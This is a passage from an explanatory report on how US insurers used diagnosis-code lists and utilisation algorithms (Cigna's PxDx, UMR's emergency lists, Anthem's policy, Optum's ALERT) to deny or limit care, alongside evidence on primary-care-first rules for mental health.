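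Some of the Danish data support a primary-care-first rule. The care manager made much less difference to people whose depression was mild at the start, which suggests that an ordinary family doctor may be enough for many of them. But to apply the rule this way, the insurer has to tell mild depression from moderate or severe, and the diagnosis code F32.A does not record severity.

Training the doctors may not be enough, either. In a German trial that Muntingh and colleagues include, family doctors provided the counselling themselves, with a specialist involved but no care manager. Their patients ended up no less anxious than those in usual care.

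Researchers who study such rules across medicine call them gatekeeping. *Shared decision making between patient and GP about referrals from primary care* gives the economic argument for it, which is that patients usually know less than their family doctor about what specialists can do for them, so specialists can create demand for their own services if there is no gatekeeper. *Differences in referral rates to specialised health care* reports that specialist referrals and the use of specialist care fell when some US states introduced gatekeeping. The rule is meant to have this effect, but referrals would also fall if people who needed a specialist gave up on seeing one, so the drop alone does not show that the right patients stayed in primary care.

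The evidence on patients' health is mixed and mostly concerns medicine in general. The review *Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems* cites a few studies in which patients' health and quality of life were similar with and without gatekeeping. It also cites research that associates gatekeeping with late diagnosis, and notes that European countries with strict gatekeeping have lower cancer survival. Those countries differ from the others in many ways besides their referral rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of gatekeeping. The review also doesn't find clear savings, since countries with gatekeeping do not spend a significantly different share of national income on health care.

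In Denmark, family doctors act as gatekeepers for mental health care. They treat most people with depression or anxiety and can refer complex cases to a psychiatrist at no charge to the patient. Curth and colleagues say that the wait for a psychiatrist or psychologist is usually long despite this gatekeeping. The wait might be even longer if patients could refer themselves.

### Dropout and delay

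Many patients never start the specialist treatment arranged for them. In SPIRIT, 45% of patients in the referral group had at least one video session with a psychologist, while 79% of those in collaborative care had at least one therapy session with the care manager at their clinic. Patients in collaborative care also averaged more sessions, 9.6 against 6.4.

The trial assigned patients at random, so the gap probably came from the two services rather than from differences between the patients. But the services differed in several ways. The care managers worked at the patient's own clinic and actively kept in touch. They also offered behavioural activation, a fairly simple therapy that helps people return to rewarding activities, while the psychologists provided more specialised treatments. After six months, the trial randomly chose some of the patients who had barely used the referral service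 to get a phone call from a psychologist encouraging them to use it, but the calls did not help.

The two groups did equally well over the year, even though far fewer patients in the referral group started therapy. This may be partly because patients in both groups took their medication about equally reliably. A missed first appointment is a poor sign, but insurers and critics who count missed appointments are not measuring harm. The main SPIRIT paper, *Comparison of Teleintegrated Care and Telereferral Care for Treating Complex Psychiatric Disorders* (2021), reports that in ordinary practice only a third of people with complex psychiatric disorders engage in specialist care, and only a tenth receive adequate treatment in primary care.

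The effect of waiting on patients is harder to establish. The simplest method is to compare people who waited a long time with people who didn't, but the two groups usually differ from the start. In SPIRIT, patients with more manic symptoms were less likely to begin therapy (the odds were 30% lower for each standard deviation increase in symptoms). If those patients later did badly, the mania could have caused both the missed therapy and the bad outcome. Bias can also make delay look harmless, because a clinic that sees its most urgent cases first leaves the least ill people waiting longest.

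The association between untreated bipolar disorder and suicide has the same weakness. It is a good reason to worry about missed diagnoses, but an insurer can't use it to estimate how much risk another 15 weeks would add.

Randomised trials of collaborative care give an indirect estimate of how much patients with depression lose by being treated in primary care first. After four to six months, patients without collaborative care were on average 0.20 standard deviations more depressed than those who had it. They were still receiving usual care, and in the Danish depression trial both groups improved. Most people with mild or moderate depression therefore probably lose little by spending a few months with a family doctor before seeing a specialist. The estimate does not apply to people who get no treatment while they wait, or to patients who need a specialist from the beginning, whom the Danish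 trials excluded.

### When family doctors cannot get paid

The carve-out may affect even a patient who is happy to see a family doctor. KFF Health News' *Patients Seek Mental Health Care From Their Doctor*, an account from the covid pandemic, describes a visit to William Sawyer, a family doctor near Cincinnati. Sawyer spent half an hour with a longtime patient, mostly on anxiety and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and prescribed an ADHD drug. His claim listed both conditions, along with obesity and a skin complaint.

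The insurer, Anthem, refused to pay because a separate company managed the plan's mental health benefits. Sawyer was not in that company's network, so the patient could have owed much of the bill. Sawyer's staff appealed, and about two weeks later Anthem agreed to pay the $87 without explaining why. Sawyer wondered whether the money was worth the trouble. KFF Health News reports that sometimes the medical insurer refuses a claim because it considers the treatment mental health care, and the company managing mental health benefits refuses it because it considers the treatment physical care.

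A primary-care-first rule combined with such a carve-out would send patients to doctors whom the plan might not pay. It is unclear how often this happens. The president of the American Academy of Family Physicians said he was hearing of more cases. The health economist Richard Frank replied that doctors exaggerate the problem, and pointed to newer billing codes for combining physical and mental health care. He thinks many primary care doctors simply don't like treating depression. If he is right, paying them reliably would remove only one obstacle.

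Some doctors change the diagnosis code to get paid. Peter Liepmann, a family doctor in California, told KFF Health News that he had at one point stopped using psychiatric codes and recorded depression as fatigue and anxiety as palpitations, because he could not get paid otherwise. His account doesn't show how common this is, but primary care doctors handled nearly 40% of all visits for depression or anxiety before the pandemic, so even occasional recoding would affect many records.

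A flag based on diagnosis codes can be wrong about individual patients. If a doctor treats someone's depression for a year but records it as fatigue, the insurer's records show no psychiatric history. When the doctor finally refers the patient to a psychiatrist, the flag may classify the depression as new unless it also checks for antidepressant prescriptions.

Substitute codes would also distort a model that learns from past claims. Suppose a practice treats 100 people with depression, of whom 30 need a psychiatrist and 70 recover without one. The doctor uses the true code for the 30, since they need a referral, but records half of the others as having fatigue. The claims then list 65 people with depression, of whom 30 (46%) needed a psychiatrist. The true share is 30%, so the model would send too many people to specialists.

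Now suppose the doctor records everyone as having fatigue until referral, and half of the 30 give up before then. The claims show only 15 people with depression, and the model learns nothing from the other 15, who also needed a psychiatrist. An insurer can't tell from the claims alone how large the error is, or even whether it makes the model too cautious or too strict. To find out, it would have to compare a sample of claims with the doctors' notes.

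### Two patients whose insurers refused to pay

Geneva Moore and a North Carolina couple each fought an insurer over intensive psychiatric treatment. Neither case involved a rule requiring primary care first, and the news organisation ProPublica, which investigated both, does not report any use of AI in either.

ProPublica's *Her Mental Health Treatment Was Helping* (2024) describes the case of Moore, a veterinary technician in Austin, Texas, who had severe depression, PTSD and anxiety. She entered an intensive outpatient programme in September 2023. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas stopped covering it in January 2024, writing in its denial letter, "You have made progress." Her therapist had noted that she was having suicidal thoughts almost every day. The therapist told a second doctor working for the insurer about these thoughts in a seven-minute call, but the doctor upheld the denial.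 The insurer's internal notes described "an absence of suicidal thoughts".

Moore could not afford $350 a day and left within a week. On her last day, she rated her suicidal thoughts and intent ten out of ten, up from seven, and a few hours later she drove herself to an emergency room. About five weeks after the first denial, the insurer approved her return to the programme. Eight days later she was so ill that she entered a psychiatric hospital, where her stay cost $38,945. The ten more weeks of outpatient treatment her therapist had asked for would have cost about $10,000.

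The timing is fairly strong evidence that the denial contributed to her decline. She got worse within days of losing coverage, and hospital records from the time connect the two. But nobody can know how she would have done with those ten weeks. She needed more intensive care again that October, after she had returned to treatment and her original programme had closed. The costs in her case also don't prove that such denials lose insurers money overall, because insurers save money on the patients who stay well after their coverage ends. A spokesperson for the insurer said that cases like those ProPublica raised were "not indicative of the experience of the vast majority of our members".

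ProPublica also found scores of lawsuits from the past decade in which judges sharply criticised insurers for using a patient's improvement to justify ending mental health coverage. In one, a federal judge in Illinois wrote that "some improvement" does not mean that treatment is no longer necessary. The lawsuits show that Moore's experience was not unique, but they do not show how common such experiences are, because few patients sue and ProPublica was looking for cases of this kind.

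The second case, which ProPublica published in September 2025, concerns Teressa Sutton-Schulman and her husband, whom the article calls L. He attempted suicide twice in 11 days in early 2024 and then developed signs of psychosis. Highmark approved his admission to a treatment centre in Raleigh in writing, then decided the stay had not been medically necessary and left the couple with a balance of about $30,600. It also refused to pay for his treatment at a clinic in Houston. One denial letter, quoted in ProPublica's podcast about the case, said L was "not suicidal, homicidal, or psychotic". Another, about his hospital treatment for an infection, referred to him as a newborn.

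Sutton-Schulman, who had trained as a paralegal, recorded her calls to Highmark and appealed. She won coverage for the Raleigh stay and the first week in Houston, but Highmark still refused to cover the other four weeks, a bill of more than $70,000. She then sought an external review, and Highmark gave her less than two hours to file the request. An independent psychiatrist, Neal Goldenberg, read nearly 200 pages of records and ruled in the couple's favour. Highmark eventually reimbursed them more than $70,000 of the $95,000 they had paid. It said in a statement that licensed physicians review requests using national guidelines, and that small errors by doctors or members can lead to initial denials, which it corrects on appeal.

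Unlike Moore, L completed his treatment, because the couple could pay for it while they fought Highmark. The harm ProPublica documents is therefore mainly financial, though Sutton-Schulman also had months of work while her husband was ill. The newborn letter Highmark sent was badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program made the mistake.

Goldenberg estimates that he sides with the insurer in about half of his cases, most of which come from Medicaid plans in Ohio, so this case does not show that external reviewers usually find against insurers. Fewer than one in 10,000 eligible patients ask for an external review. In this case, ProPublica found the instructions for doing so on page seven of a denial letter.

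## Cigna, UMR and Anthem: claims denied by diagnosis code

The closest documented cases of a diagnosis code automatically triggering a refusal come from general medicine. Cigna, Anthem and UMR, a company that processes claims for employers, each compared the diagnosis on a claim with a fixed list, and refused or questioned payment depending on whether it was on the list. This did not require a predictive model or a language model. The companies did this after treatment, so the dispute was over who paid.

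### How Cigna's PxDx works

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") system, using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. Cigna had listed the conditions for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments, and software checked the diagnosis on each claim against that list. If the diagnosis was listed for the procedure, Cigna could pay automatically. Otherwise, the software put the claim in a batch for a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, who denied the whole batch with an electronic signature.

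Former Cigna doctors said that they denied claims without opening the patient's file. One said it took about ten seconds to deny 50 claims. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director signed 121,000 of the denials, and two others signed more than 143,000 between them.

These figures do not give a denial rate, because ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved. They also don't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it found claims Cigna had a right to deny, including some for care that could harm the patient. A mismatch between test and diagnosis can mean that the patient didn't need the test.

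Muney also said Cigna wanted the system because ordinary medical refusals were expensive. Having a nurse and then a doctor look at a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test than to question it. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would produce about 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. They warned of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

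PxDx therefore sped up reviews that doctors had been doing by hand, and it also made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse claims it used to pay without review. An insurer that could sort mental health requests this cheaply might likewise start reviewing ordinary appointments.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, appealed one. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records did not show "a previously documented Vitamin D deficiency". An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

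The second doctor's reason was circular, because the test was meant to find out whether the patient had the deficiency. A plan would make the same mistake if it covered a psychiatrist's assessment for bipolar disorder only for patients already diagnosed with it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screening. In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company added that the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is refused, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports another Cigna statement that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

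Van Terheyden did have his test, as Cigna says, but a patient who has just received a $350 bill may well hesitate to have another. Software that compares two codes with a list is a simple algorithm in the ordinary sense, though not what most people mean by AI. Cigna (2025) denied in court that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

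It is hard to estimate how many of the 300,000 refusals would have been reversed on appeal. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited an overturn rate of about 80% for prior authorisation denials. She suggested only that the rate for PxDx refusals might be similar.

### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They want to represent everyone in ERISA-governed employer plans whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx, along with a separate group of Californians. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that none of the patients had shown that their plan covered the service in question.

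In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. But he let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Drozd wrote that Cigna's reading, in which an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language. Courthouse News reports that he also allowed some claims under California's unfair competition law.

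For this part of the ruling, Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. He did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked that way.

Three of the six patients could not pursue the PxDx claims because the evidence indicated that PxDx had not handled their bills. A Cigna doctor testified in writing that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and that Cigna had sent these three no such letter. The patients believed that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. A patient rerouted to primary care without a denial letter could find it even harder to bring a case.

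A fourth patient left the case by agreement on 12 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That leaves Samantha Dababneh, whose claim was also for a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch, who had spinal injections for a pinched nerve. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, both sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask the court to certify a class. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

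A similar case, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (Law360, 2023), is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witness interviews. Neither had reached trial as of late August 2026.

### UMR's lists of true emergencies

UMR belongs to UnitedHealth Group and administers self-funded employer plans. The US Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) accused UMR of breaking federal law in two ways, one of which was denying claims based solely on diagnosis codes.

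For about 371 of the at least 2,136 plans it served, UMR checked emergency room claims against one of two lists, called "True ER" and "Sudden and Severe". UMR treated a claim as payable if at least one of its diagnosis codes was on the list, and otherwise denied it without considering anything else. The department said the employers never saw the lists and had no say in which codes were on them.

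Federal law required a different test, the prudent layperson standard. Under this standard, a visit qualifies if someone with average medical knowledge, given the symptoms, could reasonably expect serious harm without immediate care. Suppose a man goes to hospital with crushing chest pain and the doctors find acid reflux. A sensible person would have feared a heart attack, so the visit qualifies. But if the claim lists only reflux, and reflux isn't on UMR's list, UMR refuses it. The department complained that UMR relied on the final diagnosis and ignored how the symptoms would have seemed at the start.

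UMR's letters made the mistake hard to challenge. They described the treatment as excluded from the plan and did not mention the legal standard. Patients could appeal informally by telephone, but UMR did not tell them.

The second accusation concerned urine drug tests, which addiction clinics use heavily, so this part of the case may have affected some behavioural care. According to the department, UMR refused every claim for these tests from August 2015 to August 2018, whatever the diagnosis. It then began to allow claims for tests done in emergency rooms and urgent care centres, after finding that 98% of the emergency room refusals were overturned on appeal, but continued to refuse all others.

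In October 2019, UMR changed the reason it gave for these refusals in its letters, from the tests not being medically necessary to UMR needing more information from the clinician. This is a reason to be careful with statistics on why insurers refuse claims. In the Massachusetts examination of UnitedHealthcare, a sister company, most disputes over mental health and substance use care were recorded as cases of missing information. Information may really have been missing in some of them, but an insurer can also use that label for claims it refuses as a matter of policy.

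UMR settled, and a judge signed the agreement on 19 March 2025, as reported in Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025). Under the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025), the payments must total at least $20.25 million:

- Patients get $68.85 for each refused drug test, or up to $172.12 if they can prove they paid more.
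- UMR reprocesses the emergency claims of its current clients' plans and pays the hospitals or clinicians what each plan owes.
- Patients in the plans of former clients can reclaim up to $353.22 per emergency visit, with proof of payment.

UMR may charge these payments to the employers' plans, but it pays the administrative costs and a civil penalty equal to 10% of the drug test payments. Charging the plans makes some sense, because they would have paid the claims if UMR had approved them. But it also means that UMR, which wrote the lists, does not pay most of the cost of correcting them.

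UMR admitted no wrongdoing and promised not to use either policy again unless the law changes to allow it. UnitedHealth said the processes were no longer in place, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial* (2025). The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the lists were unlawful.

### Anthem's policy on emergency visits

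Anthem, now called Elevance Health, also checked claims against a list of diagnoses, but its list was the opposite kind, containing diagnoses it considered non-urgent. A patient whose final diagnosis was on the list risked having to pay for the visit. Anthem introduced the policy in Kentucky in 2015 and later extended it to Georgia, Missouri and a few other states. Unlike UMR, Anthem said that a doctor would review flagged claims before it denied them.

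After protests from emergency doctors, Anthem added exceptions in early 2018. It would always pay if the patient was under 15, for example, or had received intravenous fluids or a CT scan. Doctors' groups sued over the policy in Georgia that July, and Anthem's Georgia company later dropped it. UnitedHealthcare decided in 2021 to allow similar denials of claims for emergency visits, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023). The association objected that "patients are not medical experts" and should not have to diagnose themselves.

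Two studies tested how well a final diagnosis identifies visits that did not need an emergency department. Both used a national survey of emergency visits that records the patient's symptoms on arrival as well as the final diagnosis. *Comparison of Presenting Complaint vs Discharge Diagnosis for Identifying "Nonemergency" Emergency Department Visits* (Raven, Lowe, Maselli and colleagues, 2013) used an existing research algorithm to flag diagnoses that primary care could treat. *Analysis of a Commercial Insurance Policy to Deny Coverage for Emergency Department Visits With Nonemergent Diagnoses* (Chou, Gondi, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applied Anthem's list of nonemergent diagnoses to visits by commercially insured adults.

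| | Raven and colleagues | Chou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of visits | 2009 | 2011–2015 |
| Visits flagged by final diagnosis | 6.3% | 15.7% |
| Visits with the same presenting symptoms as a flagged visit | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Share of those that needed emergency care | 11.1% | 65.1% |

The figures in the last row differ so much because the researchers defined emergency care differently. Raven and colleagues counted patients whom the triage nurse had judged to need immediate or emergency attention. Chou and colleagues also counted less urgent patients and those who had at least two diagnostic tests. Some of those tests may have been unnecessary, so 65.1% probably overestimates the share of patients who needed an emergency department. The 11.1% is probably too low, since 12.5% of the same group were ill enough to be admitted to the hospital.

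The percentage in the third row is high partly because a symptom counts as shared if even one patient with it received a flagged diagnosis. Common complaints such as chest or stomach pain therefore bring in a large share of all visits, and the percentage would tend to rise in a bigger sample even if the patients were similar. The measure also ignores age, blood pressure and anything else a nurse would check. It shows that the main symptom alone cannot separate the two groups, but it doesn't rule out sorting patients by a fuller assessment.

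Of the visits flagged by Anthem's list, 39.7% had involved emergency-level care by Chou and colleagues' definition. Since the list flagged 15.7% of visits, these made up about 6% of all the visits they studied. Anthem's reviewers and its later exceptions would have spared some of these patients a refusal, so 6% is not an estimate of how many people Anthem wrongly refused to cover.

### From emergency rooms to mental health intake

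A diagnosis made after an assessment can't show who needed the assessment. The man with chest pain found out he had reflux when doctors examined him, so he couldn't have used that diagnosis to decide whether to see them.

The same objection applies to a psychiatric assessment that an insurer judges afterwards. If a psychiatrist sees a patient to check for bipolar disorder, rules it out and records mild depression, the claim looks like one that a family doctor could have handled.

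It applies less directly to a flag used at intake, because that code comes before the specialist's assessment. An insurer can overestimate such a flag's accuracy if it tests the flag on codes assigned later. Suppose family doctors refer 1,000 people to psychiatrists, all with the code F32.A (unspecified depression), and the psychiatrists find bipolar disorder in 150 of them. The insurer uses the psychiatrists' claims to test a rule that sends patients with depression to primary care and those with bipolar disorder to a specialist. The rule sorts all 1,000 patients correctly, because the claims already contain the psychiatrists' diagnoses. At intake, everyone has the same code, so the rule sends all 1,000 to primary care, including the 150 with bipolar disorder. To get an accurate result, the insurer would have to test the rule using only the codes it had on the day of the request.

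An old diagnosis code can be more useful in mental health care than in emergency medicine, where last year's code for chest pain is little help in assessing chest pain today. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder usually last for years, so a psychiatrist's diagnosis of schizophrenia three years ago is good evidence that the patient should see a specialist now. A code for mild depression is much weaker evidence that a patient should not see one, because it may only mean that nobody has looked further. An insurer could therefore use diagnosis codes fairly safely to send people straight to a specialist, but would need more than a code to send them elsewhere.

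Researchers could repeat Raven and colleagues' study in psychiatric clinics by comparing the reason for each referral with the diagnosis after assessment. They could not include patients whom a flagged code had sent to primary care instead of a specialist, because those patients may have no specialist's diagnosis to compare with the code. The emergency patients, by contrast, had been examined before the insurer refused to pay, so they had medical records that could prove the insurer wrong.

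## UnitedHealth's ALERT: algorithms that flagged therapy as excessive

The main documented case in mental health care concerns patients already in therapy. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages mental health benefits (legally United Behavioral Health), used a set of algorithms called ALERT to flag patients who had many sessions and therapists whose practices it considered unusual. Optum's staff then questioned the therapists, and the company often stopped paying. Regulators in three states and the US Department of Labor objected that this broke the federal parity law. By 2024, Optum was running a similar programme under another name, mostly in plans that the regulators' cases had not covered.

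### From patients at risk to heavy users of therapy

ALERT stands for Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment. United Behavioral Health (2007) announced it in a letter to clinicians, with a start date of 1 July. ALERT combined the company's own system with one from PacifiCare, an insurer that UnitedHealth had acquired. Patients were to fill in a one-page questionnaire at the first visit and again around the third. Optum would review the answers alongside claims data. If it found a "targeted risk", it would write to the therapist or have a staff member, called a care advocate, phone them.

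The letter did not name the risks. ProPublica (2024) investigated ALERT using internal documents, court records and interviews with former staff, and reports that the system was originally meant to find patients at risk of suicide or substance use.

By the time of the letter, Optum had also stopped requiring therapists to send progress reports on their outpatients, and where a plan required approval for therapy, one approval lasted a year. This spared therapists a lot of paperwork and meant that Optum would learn about most patients' therapy from questionnaires and bills.

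Until Congress passed the parity law in 2008, insurers could cap the number of therapy sessions they covered. The law restricted such caps, but insurers could still refuse to pay for sessions that were not medically necessary. Reviewing every patient's therapy would have been slow and expensive, and ALERT was a cheap way to choose whose to review. Ed Jones, who helped develop the algorithms at PacifiCare, told ProPublica that using them to limit care was "perverting a process that was really pretty good".

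A patient who starts going to therapy twice a week may be in crisis. ALERT was originally intended to help get such patients more support, but Optum began using it to question whether to keep paying for their therapy.

### What triggered a review

ProPublica lists several triggers. Two concerned the patient:

- more than 20 sessions in six months
- two sessions a week for six weeks

Others concerned the therapist:

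- working more than eight hours a day
- working at weekends or on holidays
- using the same diagnosis code for most clients

Neither trigger depended on how ill the patient was. A patient in ordinary weekly therapy would set off the first by missing no more than five of the 26 sessions in six months, and a patient going twice a week would set off the second after 12 sessions.

Unlike Cigna and UMR, Optum used the diagnosis code to judge the therapist's whole practice. A therapist who gives every client the same code, or who bills for 14 hours in a day, may be billing carelessly or fraudulently. But a trauma specialist will naturally record post-traumatic stress disorder for most clients. Repeated use of one code could be a reasonable basis for a question about billing, but it is almost no evidence of whether a particular client needs therapy.

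The US Department of Labor's *Complaint for ERISA Violations* (2021) gives the fullest public account of the software. The department alleged that ALERT had more than 50 algorithms, nine of which could lead to a denial. Four relied only on how often the patient had visits, so these, at least, were fixed rules that required only counting.

ProPublica reported that ALERT flagged up to 15% of patients in outpatient care. The share whose coverage was at risk was probably smaller, since most of the algorithms could not lead to a denial.

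### The care advocate's call

When the algorithm flagged a case, a care advocate phoned the therapist. The advocate, a licensed mental health professional working from a script, asked about the patient and the treatment plan, then judged whether the therapy met Optum's guidelines for medical necessity. If the advocate thought it did not and the therapist did not agree to change the plan, the case went to peer-to-peer review, where a doctoral-level reviewer could end coverage.

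Optum could therefore reduce a patient's therapy without denying coverage. If a therapist agreed on the phone to see a patient once a week instead of twice, the patient might never receive a denial letter to appeal.

According to court records that ProPublica cites, regulators alleged that Optum paid care advocates bonuses for productivity and pushed them to get the therapist to agree to change the treatment, or refer the therapist to peer review, in 20% of their cases. At one point, the advocates were referring 40% of cases, at least double the target even without counting the changes that therapists agreed to. The reviewer could still approve the therapy, so neither number is a denial rate. If ALERT had flagged 15% of outpatients and advocates had referred 40% of those, 6% of all outpatients would have reached peer review.

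A target of this kind can do harm even if many of the flags are right. Suppose 10 of every 100 flagged patients are having therapy they don't need. To reach 20, an advocate who identifies all 10 must also pick 10 patients who do need their treatment.

The regulators alleged that the peer reviews tended to last less than 12 minutes and that the therapist had to give a "clear and compelling" reason to continue. ProPublica spoke to seven former employees who worked with ALERT. Several said they rarely came across inappropriate care and that they questioned treatment mainly because it had passed a set number of sessions. One said that a case "had to be really extreme" for the client to keep the therapy. Seven people are too few to represent the whole workforce, and unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk, but their accounts are consistent with the targets the regulators described.

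Under ALERT, software flagged cases for review and clinicians decided when to end coverage. Management allegedly set a target for how many cases should lead to a change or a referral. A rule requiring a human to make each denial would not have changed how the software selected cases or removed any such target.

### The New York figures

New York's attorney general and the Labor Department began investigating around 2016. ProPublica reports that they found Optum had denied claims for more than 34,000 therapy sessions, worth $8 million, in New York alone between 2013 and 2020. They also said in court records that the company had calculated that each use of ALERT saved about $330 per member.

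At New York's average price, $330 would pay for about 1.4 sessions. The saving per patient looks small because it is an average that presumably includes many patients who lost nothing. Someone whose coverage ended mid-treatment could lose far more.

Sources differ on when the denials stopped. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth to Pay $15.7M to Settle Mental Health Benefits Parity Case* (2021) gives an end date of 3 June 2019, based on the attorney general's account. But The Kennedy Forum's *A Breakdown of UnitedHealthcare’s Recent Parity Settlements* (2021) quotes the regulators' joint announcement, which describes denials "even during the COVID-19 pandemic", which reached New York in 2020. Optum may have stopped at different times in different plans.

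None of these figures shows how many patients needed the sessions. ProPublica notes that the regulators' filings did not specifically address whether the denials met medical guidelines. The regulators did say that some patients went into hospital after losing therapy. This is worrying, but patients who have therapy twice a week are often very ill, and some might have needed hospital care anyway.

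The regulators could bring a parity case without settling the medical question, by comparing how UnitedHealth handled mental and physical care. The Labor Department alleged that ALERT applied to all psychotherapy visits, while UnitedHealth's medical side used comparable reviews only for some physical, occupational and chiropractic therapy. It did not use them for speech therapy or home health care, which also involve repeated visits. If UnitedHealth had reviewed medical visits just as strictly, the 34,000 denials might have complied with the parity law.

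The department alleged that UnitedHealth left ALERT out of the document it gave to members who asked about limits on their mental health benefits. New York's attorney general also accused the company of hiding that ALERT's purpose was to find treatment to change or end, according to *Mental Health Parity Update*, a summary of the two cases by the law firm Manatt.

The Labor Department argued that UnitedHealth had a financial reason to reduce therapy in both main kinds of employer plan. In insured plans, UnitedHealth paid the claims itself. It advertised its services to self-funded employers partly on projected costs, so high spending could lose it customers.

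### What the regulators concluded

ProPublica writes that three states had deemed the programme illegal by the end of 2021. The regulators did reach that view, but their cases ended differently, and the two settlements contain no admission of wrongdoing.

| | Outcome | Plans covered | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Finding by the state regulator | UnitedHealthcare plans in California | Corrective plan |
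| Massachusetts, 2020 | Settlement without a lawsuit | Harvard Pilgrim's insured plans | No denials of routine outpatient care |
| New York and Labor Department, 2021 | Settlement on the day of filing | Self-funded ERISA plans nationwide and insured plans in New York | No denials through ALERT |

California's finding came from a state programme that checked whether health plans complied with the parity law. In its *Focused Survey of Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act Implementation* (2018), the California Department of Managed Health Care compared 60 medical review files with 80 for mental health and substance use. It concluded that UnitedHealthcare of California had not ensured comparable criteria for the two kinds of care. ProPublica reports that the regulator cited the company over its use of algorithms.

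The survey also shows that unequal treatment can develop unplanned. UnitedHealthcare had delegated almost all medical reviews to 106 physician groups and all mental health reviews to Optum. The physician groups accepted hospital doctors' recommendations for skilled nursing facilities without review, but Optum applied its own guidelines to all ten residential mental health stays in the sample. Carve-outs divide the work in a similar way, so a plan that uses one may not notice that its mental health reviews are stricter.

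In Massachusetts, the attorney general accused the insurer Harvard Pilgrim and Optum, which managed its mental health benefits, of using an algorithm to trigger telephone reviews after a set number of visits. Both companies denied breaking the law. They settled in February 2020 under the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance Pursuant to G.L. Chapter 93A, § 5*, which let Optum keep ALERT on several conditions. Optum had to publish a description of what triggered a review, let therapists answer in writing instead of by phone, and wait at least six months before reviewing the same patient's therapy again. It also could not suggest to therapists that a review might end in denial, since Harvard Pilgrim had agreed to stop denying routine therapy.

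This was one of several agreements. CommonWealth Beacon reports that seven companies together paid $1 million to settle parity and related allegations in the state.

No court tested the evidence in the New York and federal lawsuits either, because the parties filed the settlement together with the complaints. UnitedHealthcare's *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information* repeats that the company denied New York's allegations. The Labor Department voluntarily dropped its suit in February 2022, according to PacerMonitor's *Walsh v. United Behavioral Health et al* (2021). The department later told ProPublica, in written answers that appear alongside those of CMS (2024), that it had determined the company broke the law. It said it settled because getting money to members mattered more than winning a ruling on liability.

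### Why the settlement totals differ

Reports of the 2021 settlements give amounts from about $4 million to more than $18 million. Most of the difference arises because there were two settlements. The second concerned a separate practice, in which UnitedHealth paid less for out-of-network therapy if the therapist was not a physician. It cut the rate by 25% for psychologists and by 35% for counsellors with a master's degree. Manatt's summary of the terms gives these amounts:

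| | ALERT | Lower rates for therapists | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to members | $3.6 million | $10 million | $13.6 million |
| Federal penalty | $375,000 | $409,250 | $784,250 |
| New York penalty | $650,000 | $650,000 | $1.3 million |
| Total | $4.63 million | $11.06 million | $15.68 million |

ProPublica's figure of "more than $4 million" covers ALERT alone. The combined total is $15.6 million in the US Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M* and $15.7 million in the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealthcare will pay $15.7M in settlement of denial-of-care charges*; the two differ only by rounding. The Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group, gives a total of more than $18 million because it also counts up to $3.35 million for the lawyers and representatives in two private lawsuits over the lower rates. The payments it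 lists come to $18.25 million without the two federal penalties, and about $19 million with them.

Newsday reported that consumers would get about $14.3 million, roughly $700,000 more than the two funds contain. The reason for the difference is unclear.

About 135,000 people were to share the $13.6 million, according to Healthcare Dive, or about $100 each on average. The $3.6 million in ALERT payments covered self-funded plans across the country as well as insured plans in New York, but it was less than half the value of the sessions Optum had denied in New York alone. UnitedHealth's penalties for ALERT were about another $1 million.

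### Why the terms stopped at jurisdictional lines

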